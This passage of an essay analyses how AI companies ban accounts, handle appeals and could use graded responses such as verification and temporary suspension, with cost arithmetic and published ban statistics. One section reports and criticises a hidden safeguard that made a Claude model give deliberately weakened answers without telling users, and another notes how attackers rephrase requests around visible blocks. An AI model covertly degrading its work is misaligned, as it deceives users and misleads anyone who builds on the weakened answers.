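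Existing norms make some allowance for attackers. The Santa Clara Principles let companies withhold notice in cases such as spam, phishing and malware, if their rules state these exceptions. Article 17 exempts "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which covers much spam. The malware exception would work badly for AI accounts if a company applied it to everyone it suspected. Defenders also write and analyse malicious code, so the exception would often deny an explanation to the people most likely to need one.

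### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it tried hiding a safeguard that restricted using the model to build advanced AI. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the model would give a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

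Critics objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open AI models, called it "appalling" to lose access to leading models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. By the next day, Anthropic had said it would make the safeguard visible.

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic's explanation for hiding a safeguard. The company said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said a hidden one can be narrower, which had let it release the model quickly "with very few false positives". Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and developers using the API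 would receive a reason for each refusal. A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives as the company refined the classifiers.

Anthropic's reasoning is plausible. Attackers who can see where a block begins can rephrase a request until it falls just outside, so a visible safeguard needs a wider safety margin than a hidden one. With openness, more honest users may therefore run into the safeguard, which is awkward for people who defend due process on their behalf.

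But counting false positives leaves out much of the harm done when users can't see them. A researcher who sees a refusal can rephrase the request or use another model, but one who unknowingly receives a weakened answer may build on it for weeks. Hidden restrictions also create suspicion well beyond the 0.03%, since anyone working on AI who gets a poor answer has to wonder whether it was deliberately weakened.

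Secrecy also makes the claim of "very few false positives" hard to check. People who don't know that a safeguard affected them can't complain about it, so the company loses one of its main ways of finding mistakes. Anthropic could still have tested the classifier on harmless requests, but its statements at the time included no error rates for either version. Anthropic judged the hidden version unacceptable once users objected, but the episode doesn't establish how many extra false positives the visible version caused or how much misuse the hidden one would have stopped.

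A user can receive clear notice and a fair appeal and still be subject to a bad rule. Making the safeguard visible didn't settle whether Anthropic should restrict this work at all. Willison welcomed the change but thought dropping the restriction would have been much better.

### Rule, category and evidence

A company can disclose some things more safely than others, and publishing its rules gives away very little. Anyone developing ransomware already knows that AI companies forbid it, but a security tester may not know whether writing an exploit for a client is allowed. Users could learn this from Anthropic's July list of cybersecurity categories, which didn't reveal how the company's classifiers work.

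Telling banned users which category of rule they broke is also fairly safe. An attacker already knows from the ban that the company noticed something. Learning the category helps mainly if the attacker was doing several forbidden things at once and wants to know which one was detected. An honest user needs the category much more. Someone banned for suspected malware can send a client's written permission, and someone banned over their location can send proof of address, but neither can do much with a notice that mentions only a violation of the terms.

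Showing users their own flagged messages can expose a mistake immediately. The owner of a stolen account will recognise that they never wrote them, and a programmer may see that the suspicious text came from a web page Claude had read. An attacker would also learn which messages the company found. That risk seems worth accepting for most violations, but a company investigating a possible biological attack would have good reason to withhold the messages.

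The signals behind the decision are more sensitive. If a company reveals that it linked 50 accounts through one payment card, the person running them will use 50 cards next time. Classifier scores and thresholds would also help attackers avoid detection. Article 17 doesn't appear to require this level of detail. A company must state the facts it relied on and whether it used automation, but only as precisely as is "reasonably possible under the given circumstances", and the article doesn't mention scores or thresholds.

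An independent reviewer could examine the sensitive evidence without passing it to the user. The user would still have to trust the reviewer, but would no longer depend entirely on the company that imposed the ban. The outside bodies under Article 21, such as Appeals Centre Europe, could do this for online platforms if the companies cooperated, but so far the companies mostly haven't. The centre's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers the year to March 2026, found that in the vast majority of account suspension cases, platforms were "unable or unwilling" to provide the content the centre needed to review their decisions.

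## The case for more than two responses

Even an independent reviewer who sees all the evidence can only uphold a ban or lift it, and people who favour graded responses object to having only those two options. Suppose a company bans every account with more than a 9% chance of belonging to a misuser. It then treats a user at 10% the same as one who is almost certainly an attacker, and leaves a user at 8% alone, though it can barely tell 8% from 10%. With more responses available, the company could ask both users for more information and permanently ban only those it is fairly sure are misusers.

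One argument for having more than two responses comes from pattern recognition, where researchers asked what a system should do when it can't tell which category a case belongs to. Another comes from the study of business regulation and concerns how people behave after being warned.

### Letting a classifier defer

Most classifiers give an answer even when the answer is little more than a guess. In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition system should decline to answer and pass the case on. Researchers call this the reject option, meaning that the system rejects its own prediction, not the user.

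*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) sets out Chow's rule. If a wrong answer carries a loss of 1 and declining to answer carries a loss of *c*, the system should decline whenever its most likely answer has a probability of 1 − *c* or less. If the loss from declining is a tenth of the loss from an error, the system should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. With two possible answers, one is always at least 50% likely, so the system should never decline if the loss from declining is more than half the loss from an error.

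*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguous cases from novel ones. In an ambiguous case, the classes overlap, sometimes because the data lack the fact that would separate them, and more training examples won't help. With penetration testing, the missing fact is the tester's contract, so it makes sense to ask for it. A novel case is unlike anything in the training data. It might be a harmless new use or an input built to fool the classifier, so a person may need to look at the request.

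Chow's rule doesn't quite fit AI accounts. Its simple form treats both kinds of error as equally bad, and its fixed penalty for declining to decide ignores what a flagged user does while waiting for a decision. Doctors face a problem more like this one, because a patient may get worse during tests. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived two thresholds for it in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). The doctor should withhold treatment if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treat without further tests if it is above the upper one, and otherwise test and act on the result.

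### Adding verification

An AI company can use the same structure, with a ban in place of the treatment and step-up verification in place of the test. Step-up verification means asking a user for more proof of identity or purpose only when the risk looks higher than usual.

Suppose, as before, that a missed misuser costs 1,000 and a wrongful ban costs 100. Verification costs an honest user 5 and lets 20% of an attacker's harm through, because some attackers pass the check or do damage before it. If *p* is the probability of misuse, the expected costs are:

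- allow: 1,000*p*
- ban: 100(1 − *p*)
- verify: 5(1 − *p*) + 200*p*, or 5 + 195*p*

Verification has a lower expected loss than allowing when 5 + 195*p* is less than 1,000*p*, or when *p* is above about 0.6%. It has a lower expected loss than a ban when 5 + 195*p* is less than 100(1 − *p*), or when *p* is below about 32%.

| Probability of misuse | Allow | Verify | Ban | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
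| 0.1% | 1 | 5 | 100 | Allow |
| 1% | 10 | 7 | 99 | Verify |
| 9.1% | 91 | 23 | 91 | Verify |
| 20% | 200 | 44 | 80 | Verify |
| 32.2% | 322 | 68 | 68 | Verify or ban |
| 50% | 500 | 103 | 50 | Ban |

With only two responses, the company switches from allowing to banning at 9.1%. A third response helps most there, because allowing and banning are equally bad at that point and verification is a quarter as bad.

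In the running example, verifying every flagged account costs about 2.3 million, compared with 9 million for leaving them all alone and about 10 million for banning them all. Of the 2.3 million, 0.5 million falls on honest users and 1.8 million is harm from misusers. The company shouldn't verify unflagged accounts, because the chance that one belongs to a misuser is far below the 0.6% at which a check becomes worthwhile.

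All this depends on the company knowing *p*. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes a separate threshold for each class as a partial remedy.

A middle response makes moderate errors in *p* less serious. If the company estimates 9% and the truth is 3% or 27%, verification is still the best choice. A company that can only allow or ban should allow at 3% and ban at 27%, so acting on the 9% estimate would be wrong in one of those cases. But a middle response doesn't prevent the large errors a badly calibrated classifier can cause. In the earlier example, where a 90% score meant a 0.09% chance of misuse, a company that trusted the score would ban a user it should have allowed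 without verification.

### How good the check has to be

The cost of 5 per honest user is an average that has to include those who fail the check. If the paperwork costs everyone 1, and 4% of honest users lose their accounts because they can't produce the right documents, the average is already 5. If 20% can't produce them, it rises to 21. Verification would still be the best choice when the chance that a user is an attacker is between about 3% and 28%, but nearly all of the cost to honest users would fall on those who lose their accounts.

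The share of harm that gets through matters more. If verification lets through 95% of the harm instead of 20%, its expected cost becomes 5 + 945*p*. Verification is then better than allowing only when *p* is above 9.1%, and better than banning only when *p* is below 9.1%. The range in which it was the best choice shrinks to a single point, where all three responses have the same expected cost.

The general condition is short. Let *V* be what verification costs an honest user, *F* the cost of a wrongful ban and *L* the share of harm that verification lets through. There is some probability at which verification is the best choice only if

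*V* / *F* + *L* < 1

The harm from a miss affects where the range lies but doesn't appear in this condition, because a company could always ban flagged accounts at random. Banning one in 20 would impose an average loss of 5 on each honest user and let 95% of the harm through. A check adds nothing unless it does better than random banning.

The same condition applies to other middle responses. A warning barely inconveniences honest users, so it can be useful even if most attackers ignore it. A week's suspension hurts honest users much more, so it has to prevent much more harm.

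### Escalating when a user doesn't cooperate

So far the company has estimated *p* from the outside. A warning gives it new evidence, because the user may stop, explain or carry on. Business regulators have long relied on such reactions. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) asked when an agency should persuade a business to obey the law and when it should punish the business.

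The book draws on John Braithwaite's fieldwork with nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies. Some managers made expensive improvements even when refusing carried almost no legal risk, because they thought it was right or because it was the law. Others took advantage of lenient inspectors. The same manager could do both at different times. Persuasion alone therefore invites exploitation, while starting with punishment insults people who would have cooperated and teaches them to resist.

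Ayres and Braithwaite proposed an enforcement pyramid. In their example, an agency begins with persuasion, then moves through a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution and a temporary licence suspension before revoking the licence permanently. The agency moves up the pyramid only when the business doesn't cooperate, and moves back down when it does. This is a form of tit-for-tat, a strategy from game theory in which a player cooperates until the other side cheats, then retaliates, and forgives once the other side cooperates again.

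The threat of severe action at the top helps the mild steps at the bottom work. Ayres and Braithwaite cite Chester Bowles, who worked on US price controls during the Second World War. Bowles concluded that 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would probably obey as long as the dishonest 5% faced a credible threat. These figures were one official's impression, and Braithwaite's fieldwork doesn't estimate how common each motive is.

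Ayres and Braithwaite also argued that an agency with only one drastic sanction often can't use it. A regulator that can only take a television station off the air will let most violations pass. This argument applies less well to individual AI accounts, which Anthropic bans by the million. It may apply to large business customers, since suspending one could cut off thousands of people who did nothing wrong.

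Milder steps also bring in information. Inspectors who took a friendly, persuasive approach learned more than those who came as enforcers. In mines, safety managers would take the friendly inspectors aside and point out dangers that head office had refused to pay to fix. Similarly, an AI company that asks a business customer about suspicious traffic might learn that someone has stolen the customer's key, which would be harder to find out after cutting the customer off.

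AI companies already have much of what they need for graded responses, including several sanctions short of a ban. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes usage limits that differ between customers. Anthropic allows 50 requests a minute in its lowest tier and 4,000 in a higher one. Keeping a suspicious account at the lower limit would slow a mass phishing campaign 80-fold, but would hardly hinder someone who needs one dangerous answer. OpenAI customers qualify for higher tiers by spending more, which is little evidence of what they intend.

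The comparison with business regulation breaks down when attackers can disappear. The law professor Eric Goldman (2021), in *Content Moderation Remedies*, points out that a pyramid works only when the two sides deal with each other repeatedly, so it fails when users do harm and never return, or return under new identities. Ayres and Braithwaite accepted that persuasion will fail in one-off encounters with someone who cares only about profit. They also said that some actors respond to neither duty nor self-interest, and that the law needs sanctions that make it impossible for them to continue.

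Braithwaite later argued that a regulator should start with dialogue even when a nuclear plant's operator puts thousands of lives at risk. A regulator can do that because it knows who runs the plant and can close it the next day, whereas an AI company may know only a user's email address and payment card.

Tit-for-tat also lets a persistent cheat win once before the other side retaliates. One loss is tolerable for a price regulator, but not for a company worried about an engineered virus.

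### What a temporary restriction buys

Goldman suggests that when a company suspects a violation but can't prove it, it should use a milder remedy while more facts emerge. Goldman compares this to a preliminary injunction, a court order that, unlike a permanent injunction, can restrain someone before a trial has established that they broke the law. The judge considers how likely the claim is to succeed and how much the order would hurt each side, and can tailor the order accordingly.

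Lavi (2026), in *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*, applies a stricter version to automated account suspensions. In one example, a system has repeated flags, a high confidence score and earlier suspicious activity, but nobody has checked the context. The signals might come from a compromised device or a false correlation. Under Lavi's rule, no number of flags can make up for the missing check, so the system must defer the decision, refer it upwards or ask for information. None of these steps stops an attacker in the meantime, but a temporary restriction can.

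The value of a temporary suspension depends on how fast the harm happens. If 10 of 11 flagged accounts are honest and one belongs to a misuser, then at the costs used above (100 for each wrongful ban and 1,000 for missing a misuser), banning them all costs 1,000, and so does leaving them all alone. The company could instead suspend all 11 for a day, at a cost of 2 to each honest user, while a reviewer who judges 90% of accounts correctly investigates. The suspensions would cost 20, one expected wrongful ban would cost 100, and a 10% chance of releasing the misuser would cost another 100, for a total of 220.

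Most of the reduction in losses comes from the review. If the reviewer learns nothing, the company ends the day with the same decision to make, and the honest users have lost 20. In this example, suspending the accounts during the review reduces the total loss only if more than about 2% of the misuser's harm would otherwise happen that day. If 60% would happen by then, reviewing the accounts without suspending them leads to a total loss of 740. If only 1% would happen, the total is 209, so the company should leave the accounts open while it investigates.

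Neither a suspension nor a ban helps if the user received the dangerous answer before being flagged. Only a safeguard that blocks the answer itself can prevent that harm. If the danger lies in the next answer, a full suspension works as well as a ban, but a warning or a rate limit still lets the user ask for it.

A restriction also has to do the user little harm before it is lifted. A day without an account may not matter much to a programmer, but a week could be the full length of a penetration tester's contract. Someone responding to a live break-in might not be able to go an hour without access. The company could reduce this harm by restricting only the flagged activity and leaving the rest of the account open.

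Temporary measures also help honest users who don't appeal, which permanent bans with an appeal do not. In the earlier example of an appeal system, 2,000 of the 5,000 honest users facing a sanction never appealed. They would lose their accounts for good under a permanent ban, but would get them back without doing anything under a suspension that expires unless the company finds more evidence. Misusers would also get their accounts back if the company failed to investigate them in time.

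### What can go wrong with more categories

Each added response creates another boundary where a company can misjudge users. Reviewers also take longer to choose. Goldman imagines reviewers who handle one case a minute and need ten more seconds to pick from a menu of remedies, which adds more than 15% to their work. For the 109,000 flagged accounts in the running example, that is about 300 extra hours. Reviewers will also disagree more often about which response fits, and users who get the harsher one will reasonably feel unfairly treated.

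But most of these additional mistakes are smaller. With two responses, every error causes the full loss of 100 or 1,000. With three, checking an honest user who should have been left alone causes a loss of 5, and checking a misuser who should have been banned causes a loss of 200. Fifteen responses would be harder to defend, because reviewers couldn't apply them consistently and neighbouring responses would differ too little to matter.

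A more serious worry is that companies will use mild sanctions too freely. In the example, verification becomes worthwhile at a 0.6% chance of misuse, where the company checks about 160 honest users for every misuser. At the two-response threshold, it bans ten honest users for every misuser. A graded system may therefore bother many more people while doing less harm to each of them. Repeated checks also add up. A security tester who has to pass 20 checks in a year loses as much as they would from one wrongful ban, but the company's ban figures won't include that loss.

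Mild sanctions are also easier to hide. Goldman's list of remedies includes the shadowban, in which a social media service hides a user's posts from everyone else, possibly without telling the user. People can't complain about a restriction they don't know about, as with Fable 5's hidden safeguard. The arguments for giving users notice and reasons therefore apply to mild sanctions too, though a short message may be enough for a short restriction.

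A company can remember that the tester passed and check them less often, but patient attackers can earn the same trust. An attacker who behaves well for a year has the same clean record as an honest user. Requiring a clean record does exclude impatient attackers, but those who remain may be better organised. Trusted status also gives attackers more reason to steal old accounts. A company can limit the damage by letting a good record reduce routine checks but not unlock the most dangerous capabilities.

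### When a plain ban remains best

A ban is the best response when the evidence is already strong. In the example, that means a probability above about 32% that the user is an attacker. This is well short of proof, so people who insist on due process would still object to some of these bans. A user who has ignored warnings or failed verification may reach that level even if the first flag was weak. An attacker whom the company has identified and banned before will usually be above it from the start.

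A plain ban also makes sense when it would harm an honest user little more than a check would. If someone created thousands of accounts by script an hour ago, hardly any of them contain work that an honest person could lose. If *F* is 5 and the burden of verification is also 5, verification is never the better choice, at any probability.

The hardest cases are those where a miss would be catastrophic. If the cost of a miss is 1,000,000, the 20% of harm that gets past verification is so large that a ban has a lower expected cost once the chance that an account belongs to an attacker exceeds about 0.05%. For the flagged accounts in the running example, where that chance is about 8%, verification would have to stop 99.9% of the harm to match a ban. An ordinary identity check is unlikely to do that. Withholding the dangerous capability might, but if the company can't separate it from the rest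 of the model, or the user keeps finding ways around the block, a ban is the only remaining option.

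## What published ban and appeal figures show

The weight that banned users' complaints deserve depends partly on how many bans are wrong. Some of the most useful figures on this come from Anthropic, which reports twice a year how many accounts it banned, how many appeals it received and how many bans it overturned. Its *Platform Security* (2025) covers the second half of 2024, and three later updates continue the series to June 2026. The last three columns of the table are calculated from those counts.

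| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturns | Bans appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Bans reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–Dec 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| Jan–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–Dec 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| Jan–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

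Neither of the last two figures in the bottom row gives the error rate for all bans. Reading 0.37% as the share of bans that were mistakes assumes that every ban nobody appealed was correct. The 10.6% figure covers only people who appealed, and they may differ from the other people who were banned.

The counts alone are consistent with almost any rate of wrongful bans. If Anthropic decided all 398,000 appeals correctly, 42,000 of those bans were wrong and 356,000 were right. Nobody appealed the other 11 million, so the true share of wrongful bans could be anything from 0.37% to 97%. Some bans overturned in early 2026 may also date from 2025, which this range does not account for.

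### How many silent users were wronged

If the people who stayed silent were wronged as often as those who appealed, about 1.2 million of the 11.4 million bans were mistakes.

That estimate could be far too high, because someone who creates accounts by script has little reason to appeal when one is closed. Suppose 10 million of the bans correctly hit fake accounts and nobody appealed them. The 398,000 appeals then came from the owners of the other 1.4 million accounts. Applying the 10.6% to that group gives about 148,000 wrongful bans, or 1.3% of all bans.

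Anthropic doesn't publish how many of its bans are of fake accounts, which can easily make up most of a company's total. Meta (2026) reports acting against 692 million fake Facebook accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. That increase of roughly 400 million gives outsiders almost no information about how many dangerous people use Facebook.

The estimate of 1.2 million could also be too low. Some honest users never appeal because they miss the notice, give up, or switch to another company's model. Others appeal and lose because the reviewer repeats the original mistake. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user was still locked out after a mass suspension in mid-2026. A reply suggested that the appeal might have been processed before OpenAI fixed the wider problem. A rejection like that would make the original ban look correct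 in the statistics. People who run many fake accounts can also file appeals in bulk, which lowers the overturn rate without making any ban more accurate.

Two unknowns matter most here: how many wronged users appeal, and how many of those appeals succeed. If every overturn corrects a real mistake, then

wrongful bans = overturns / (share of wronged users who appeal × share of their appeals that succeed)

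For the 42,000 overturns in early 2026, this gives the following estimates.

| Wronged users who appeal | Their appeals that succeed | Wrongful bans | Share of all bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 93,000 | 0.8% |
| 20% | 80% | 260,000 | 2% |
| 10% | 50% | 840,000 | 7% |
| 3.5% | 100% | 1.2 million | 11% |
| 3.5% | 50% | 2.4 million | 21% |

All of these rows are plausible. In the first, users depend on their accounts and the company listens to them. In the last, wrongly banned users are no more likely to appeal than other banned users, and reviewers miss half of the wrongful bans they review.

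Overturns can be mistakes too. If reviewers granted one in ten undeserved appeals, that alone could produce nearly 40,000 overturns, even if almost every ban had been right. Such errors seem unlikely to explain all the overturns, since Anthropic granted only about 3% of appeals in 2025. But reviewers may have become more lenient since then, so even 42,000 isn't a firm minimum.

Still, the figures make a very high error rate hard to believe. In the earlier example, a company that banned every flagged account would be wrong about eleven times in twelve. At that rate, Anthropic would have banned about 10.5 million honest users in six months, and only one in 250 of them would have got their account back on appeal. Real bans are probably much more accurate because of staff review and the large number of easily recognised fake accounts.

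Even at an error rate of 21%, about four bans in five would be correct. That is accurate enough, on average, if a wrongful ban and a missed violator do equal harm, because the threshold for a ban is then a 50% chance that the user is a violator. But the error rate for disputed bans could be very different from the average. If most banned accounts are obvious fakes, the overall error rate can be low even when a security tester banned for suspected malware has an even chance of being innocent.

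### Why the 2026 figures rose

Between late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic's bans and the appeals against them both rose roughly eightfold, while the number of bans it overturned rose 25-fold. The share of bans overturned therefore tripled. If wrongly banned users were as likely as before to appeal and win, the share of bans that were wrongful also tripled.

The overturn rate also rises when a company reviews appeals better, even if its bans are no worse. Reviewers who have more time, or who can see documents from users, will reverse wrongful bans they used to uphold, which leaves honest users better off. A low overturn rate is equally ambiguous, because it can come from accurate bans or from reviewers who rarely change their minds.

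A single fault could also explain much of the rise. Automated rules can ban many people for the same wrong reason, and about 40,000 extra overturns is small compared with 10 million extra bans. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that a bug in late 2025 very briefly more than doubled false positives on posts. A half-yearly total from Anthropic would not show whether its mistakes came in one week or steadily over six months.

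The stated grounds for bans have also changed. For the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, Anthropic named only violations of its usage policy. Its January 2026 update, which covered late 2025, added violations of its consumer and commercial terms of service and its rules on supported regions. Anthropic may already have been banning people on those grounds, so the new wording doesn't prove that it started counting differently. Still, the four rows of the table can't be treated as a consistent measure of harmful use.

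The new wording doesn't explain the jump in 2026 either, because Anthropic first used it with the figure of 1.45 million and used it again in July when it reported 11.4 million. Something else must have changed, such as the number of users, the number of fake accounts or how hard the company looked for them.

Anthropic has been trying to stop Chinese companies from using its models. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to extract more than 16 million exchanges from Claude to train their own models. Thousands of accounts would be a tiny fraction of the extra 10 million bans.

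Resale may involve many more accounts. The Free Press Journal describes efforts to target "transfer station" services, which relay requests from users in China through Claude accounts held overseas. Anthropic said it was continually developing its detection systems and banning accounts that broke its regional rules. Such a campaign could produce many bans that are correct under the rules but affect people who only wanted a coding assistant. No published count shows how many of the 11.4 million bans resulted from it.

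Anthropic does break down its child safety reports. For early 2026, it attributes 12,614 to matches with known abuse images, 2,018 to a classifier that looks for new ones, and 193 to other cases such as grooming. A similar breakdown of bans, appeals and overturns would show whether the 10.6% comes mostly from people banned over their location or from people accused of something dangerous.

### What OpenAI and Google count

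OpenAI announced a Community Safety Report on 30 October 2026 but has not yet published one. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the first edition is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026, with updates every six months. OpenAI has promised data on how well its safeguards work but hasn't said which measures it will include. Rijo notes that the company has not committed to publishing the number of bans.

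OpenAI's announcement includes a count of police referrals but no number of accounts banned or paused, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after ChatGPT has ended several of that account's chats over violence. Both numbers will matter in future reports, because if OpenAI reported only permanent bans, a switch from bans to pauses would look like a drop in enforcement.

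For the first half of 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 794 government requests for user data and 126,597 child safety reports to the US clearinghouse that handles them. The page has no totals for bans, appeals or overturned bans.

OpenAI's European report comes closer, because the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires figures on moderation and complaints. But it covers only users in the EU, and OpenAI files warnings under suspension of the service, so the number of "suspensions" includes people who never lost access. If OpenAI removes a custom GPT from view and also closes its maker's account, that counts as two actions over one piece of content. The total therefore can't be read as a count of banned people or of offending items.

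Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), which covers May to December 2025, includes web addresses blocked by an outside search provider as well as action against accounts. Anthropic says the official template is "not always suitable for a service like Claude.ai". Regulators designed the template for services that host and remove what users post, so it is a poor fit for bans over harmful prompts or a false location.

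OpenAI also publishes case studies of attackers it has caught. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how the company banned a "cluster" of ChatGPT accounts that were promoting a supposed expert community based in Israel. Investigators had looked beyond the chats and found a website with copied academic work. A case like this is good evidence that some bans are correct, but it can't show how often ordinary bans are, because a company tends to write up the investigations it is surest about.

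Basic ban figures are hard to find for Google. Google's *EU DSA Report* for the first half of 2025 breaks down orders from national authorities by service, with columns for Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube but none for Gemini. Readers can't use those tables to work out how many Gemini users Google banned or how many of those bans were mistakes.

### What social media appeals add

Social media companies and online shops publish far more about appeals. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) says users challenged 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. That is about three times Anthropic's latest overturn rate, but it covers deleted and hidden posts as well as closed accounts, so it isn't a rate for bans.

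The share of decisions reversed on appeal varies too much between companies to serve as a benchmark. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* compiles the platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. Platforms reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints with a disclosed outcome. The rate was 9.6% at YouTube, 46.2% at TikTok and 93.5% at the clothing retailer SHEIN. Google Search received 17.8 million complaints and disclosed no outcomes.

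The analysis calls the reversal rate the closest thing available to a "self-graded error rate". I'd give it less weight, because it depends heavily on who complains. YouTube imposed about 1.5 million suspensions for manifestly unfounded complaints in the same six months, which suggests that it received many hopeless complaints. These would lower its reversal rate however accurate its original decisions were. SHEIN's high rate may mean that sellers complain mainly when they can easily show that a product is allowed.

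In the same compilation, platforms lost 85.5% of the 7,770 disputes that went to an outside body and reached a decision. The author wonders whether stronger cases are more likely to reach this stage or platforms are too lenient when reviewing their own decisions. Figures from Appeals Centre Europe suggest another explanation. In the year to March 2026, 88% of its decisions went against the platform, but in most of these the platform had failed to send the content, so the user won by default. When the centre could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time.

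The centre's figures are unusually useful for studying bans because they separate account suspensions from removed posts. Users sent it more than 14,000 requests about suspended accounts, of which more than 5,000 were eligible. It received the material it needed to decide fewer than 150 of the eligible cases, and overturned the suspension in 35% of those. For removed posts, it reviewed nearly 600 cases and overturned the removal in 52%.

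Among the cases the centre could check, account suspensions were overturned less often than post removals. But it reviewed less than 3% of the eligible suspension disputes, and the platforms controlled which ones. If they tended to send material when it supported their decision, the 35% overturn rate is too low for suspension disputes in general. The centre also doesn't take cases about hacked accounts or impersonation, where an innocent owner might have a strong claim.

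The centre also reviews only the last post that led to a suspension, checking whether it broke the rules. A user could lose on that point and still fairly complain that the suspension was too harsh. If an AI account was banned over a pattern of requests, the last message might be of little help in judging the ban.

### Meta's estimate of its own mistakes

Meta has a better way of measuring errors, but uses it for content. In January 2025 it estimated that one or two in every ten removals might have been mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) repeats the estimate and says it refers to December 2024, when the company was removing millions of items a day. The estimate excludes large spam attacks, and including them would probably have made the overall error rate look lower.

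Meta later began to publish regular figures for precision, here the share of removals that were correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put it at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By the middle of 2026, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* put the averages at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. These figures look better than the first estimate, but they may not cover the same kinds of removals. The newer measure includes most enforcement of Meta's content rules, and Meta doesn't say whether it leaves out the same spam attacks.

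In the 2025 figures, Meta also said that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. The roughly one-in-ten figure is based on the same mistakes, divided by removed posts instead of all posts. The 0.1% figure is more useful for understanding the effect on a typical user, while the one-in-ten figure is needed to judge whether to trust a removal. An AI company could similarly report a tiny error rate for bans by dividing wrongful bans by all of its users.

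Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes how the company samples content it has acted against and has people label each item again as violating or not. It may use two reviewers, with a third to settle disagreements, and it gives a range to allow for sampling error. The sample can include items whose owners never complained, which avoids the main weakness of appeal figures.

Meta also measures precision separately for different kinds of harm. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam each quarter but on fewer than 10 million posts for violence and incitement. Applying the spam error rate to those posts would give a meaningless answer, so Meta calculates the number of mistakes for each harm and adds them up.

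None of this shows that 9% of account bans are wrong, at Meta or at an AI company. A removal concerns one post, which a second reviewer can read in full, while a ban may rest on months of behaviour, shared payment details or an estimated location. Meta says it audits some banned accounts, but its published precision measure is for content. Outside scrutiny of its bans is also recent. In June 2026 the Oversight Board decided *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures*, part of the first review of how Meta disables accounts. A single case can lead to a better rule, but it is too little data to estimate an error rate.

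### Auditing a random sample of bans

An AI company could settle most of this by re-reviewing a random sample of its bans, including those that nobody appealed, and publishing the results for each ground for banning. If reviewers checked 1,000 bans made on one ground and found 100 mistakes, the error rate for all bans on that ground would be about 10%, give or take two percentage points, whether the company had banned 100,000 accounts or 11 million. Covering five grounds would take 5,000 reviews, slightly more than 1% of the number of appeals Anthropic received in early 2026.

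Separate results for each type of ban matter because an overall error rate can hide large differences between them. Suppose a company bans 10 million fake accounts, 1% of them wrongly, 1 million users over their location, 5% wrongly, and 400,000 users for harmful use, 20% wrongly. Its overall error rate is about 2%, or 230,000 wrongful bans. A penetration tester banned for harmful use who saw only that overall rate would greatly underestimate how often such bans are wrong.

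The reviewers should not know what the company originally decided. They could guess if every file came from a banned account, so the sample should also include accounts that staff had reviewed and cleared. Those accounts would give some idea of how often staff clear real misusers, but they wouldn't reveal misuse that no classifier had flagged. In the running example, only one unflagged account in 100,000 belongs to a misuser, so a sample of 1,000 unflagged accounts would almost certainly contain no misusers.

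Reviewers also make mistakes, and these matter most when wrongful bans are rare. Suppose 1% of bans are wrong and each reviewer misjudges 5% of cases. A single reviewer would label about 6% of the bans as wrong, and most of those labels would be mistakes. With two reviewers and a third to break ties, the figure would fall to 1.7% if their errors were independent.

Three auditors reviewing the same ban will often lack the same evidence. None of them will have seen a penetration tester's contract, for example, so they may all make the same mistake. They would have to ask the sampled users for evidence, including users who never appealed. Many wouldn't reply and some would lie, so the audit should report the cases it can't settle as unresolved. If an audit of 1,000 bans found 60 clearly wrong, 840 clearly right and 100 unresolved, the error rate would be somewhere between 6% and 16%. That range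 is still wide, but much narrower than 0.37% to 97%.

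## What it costs to treat an honest user as an attacker

An audit could show how many bans are wrong, but not how much harm each one does. The examples so far mostly use 100 for *F*, the cost of a wrongful ban, to keep the arithmetic easy. Real losses vary widely between users, and the threshold for a ban should vary with those losses.

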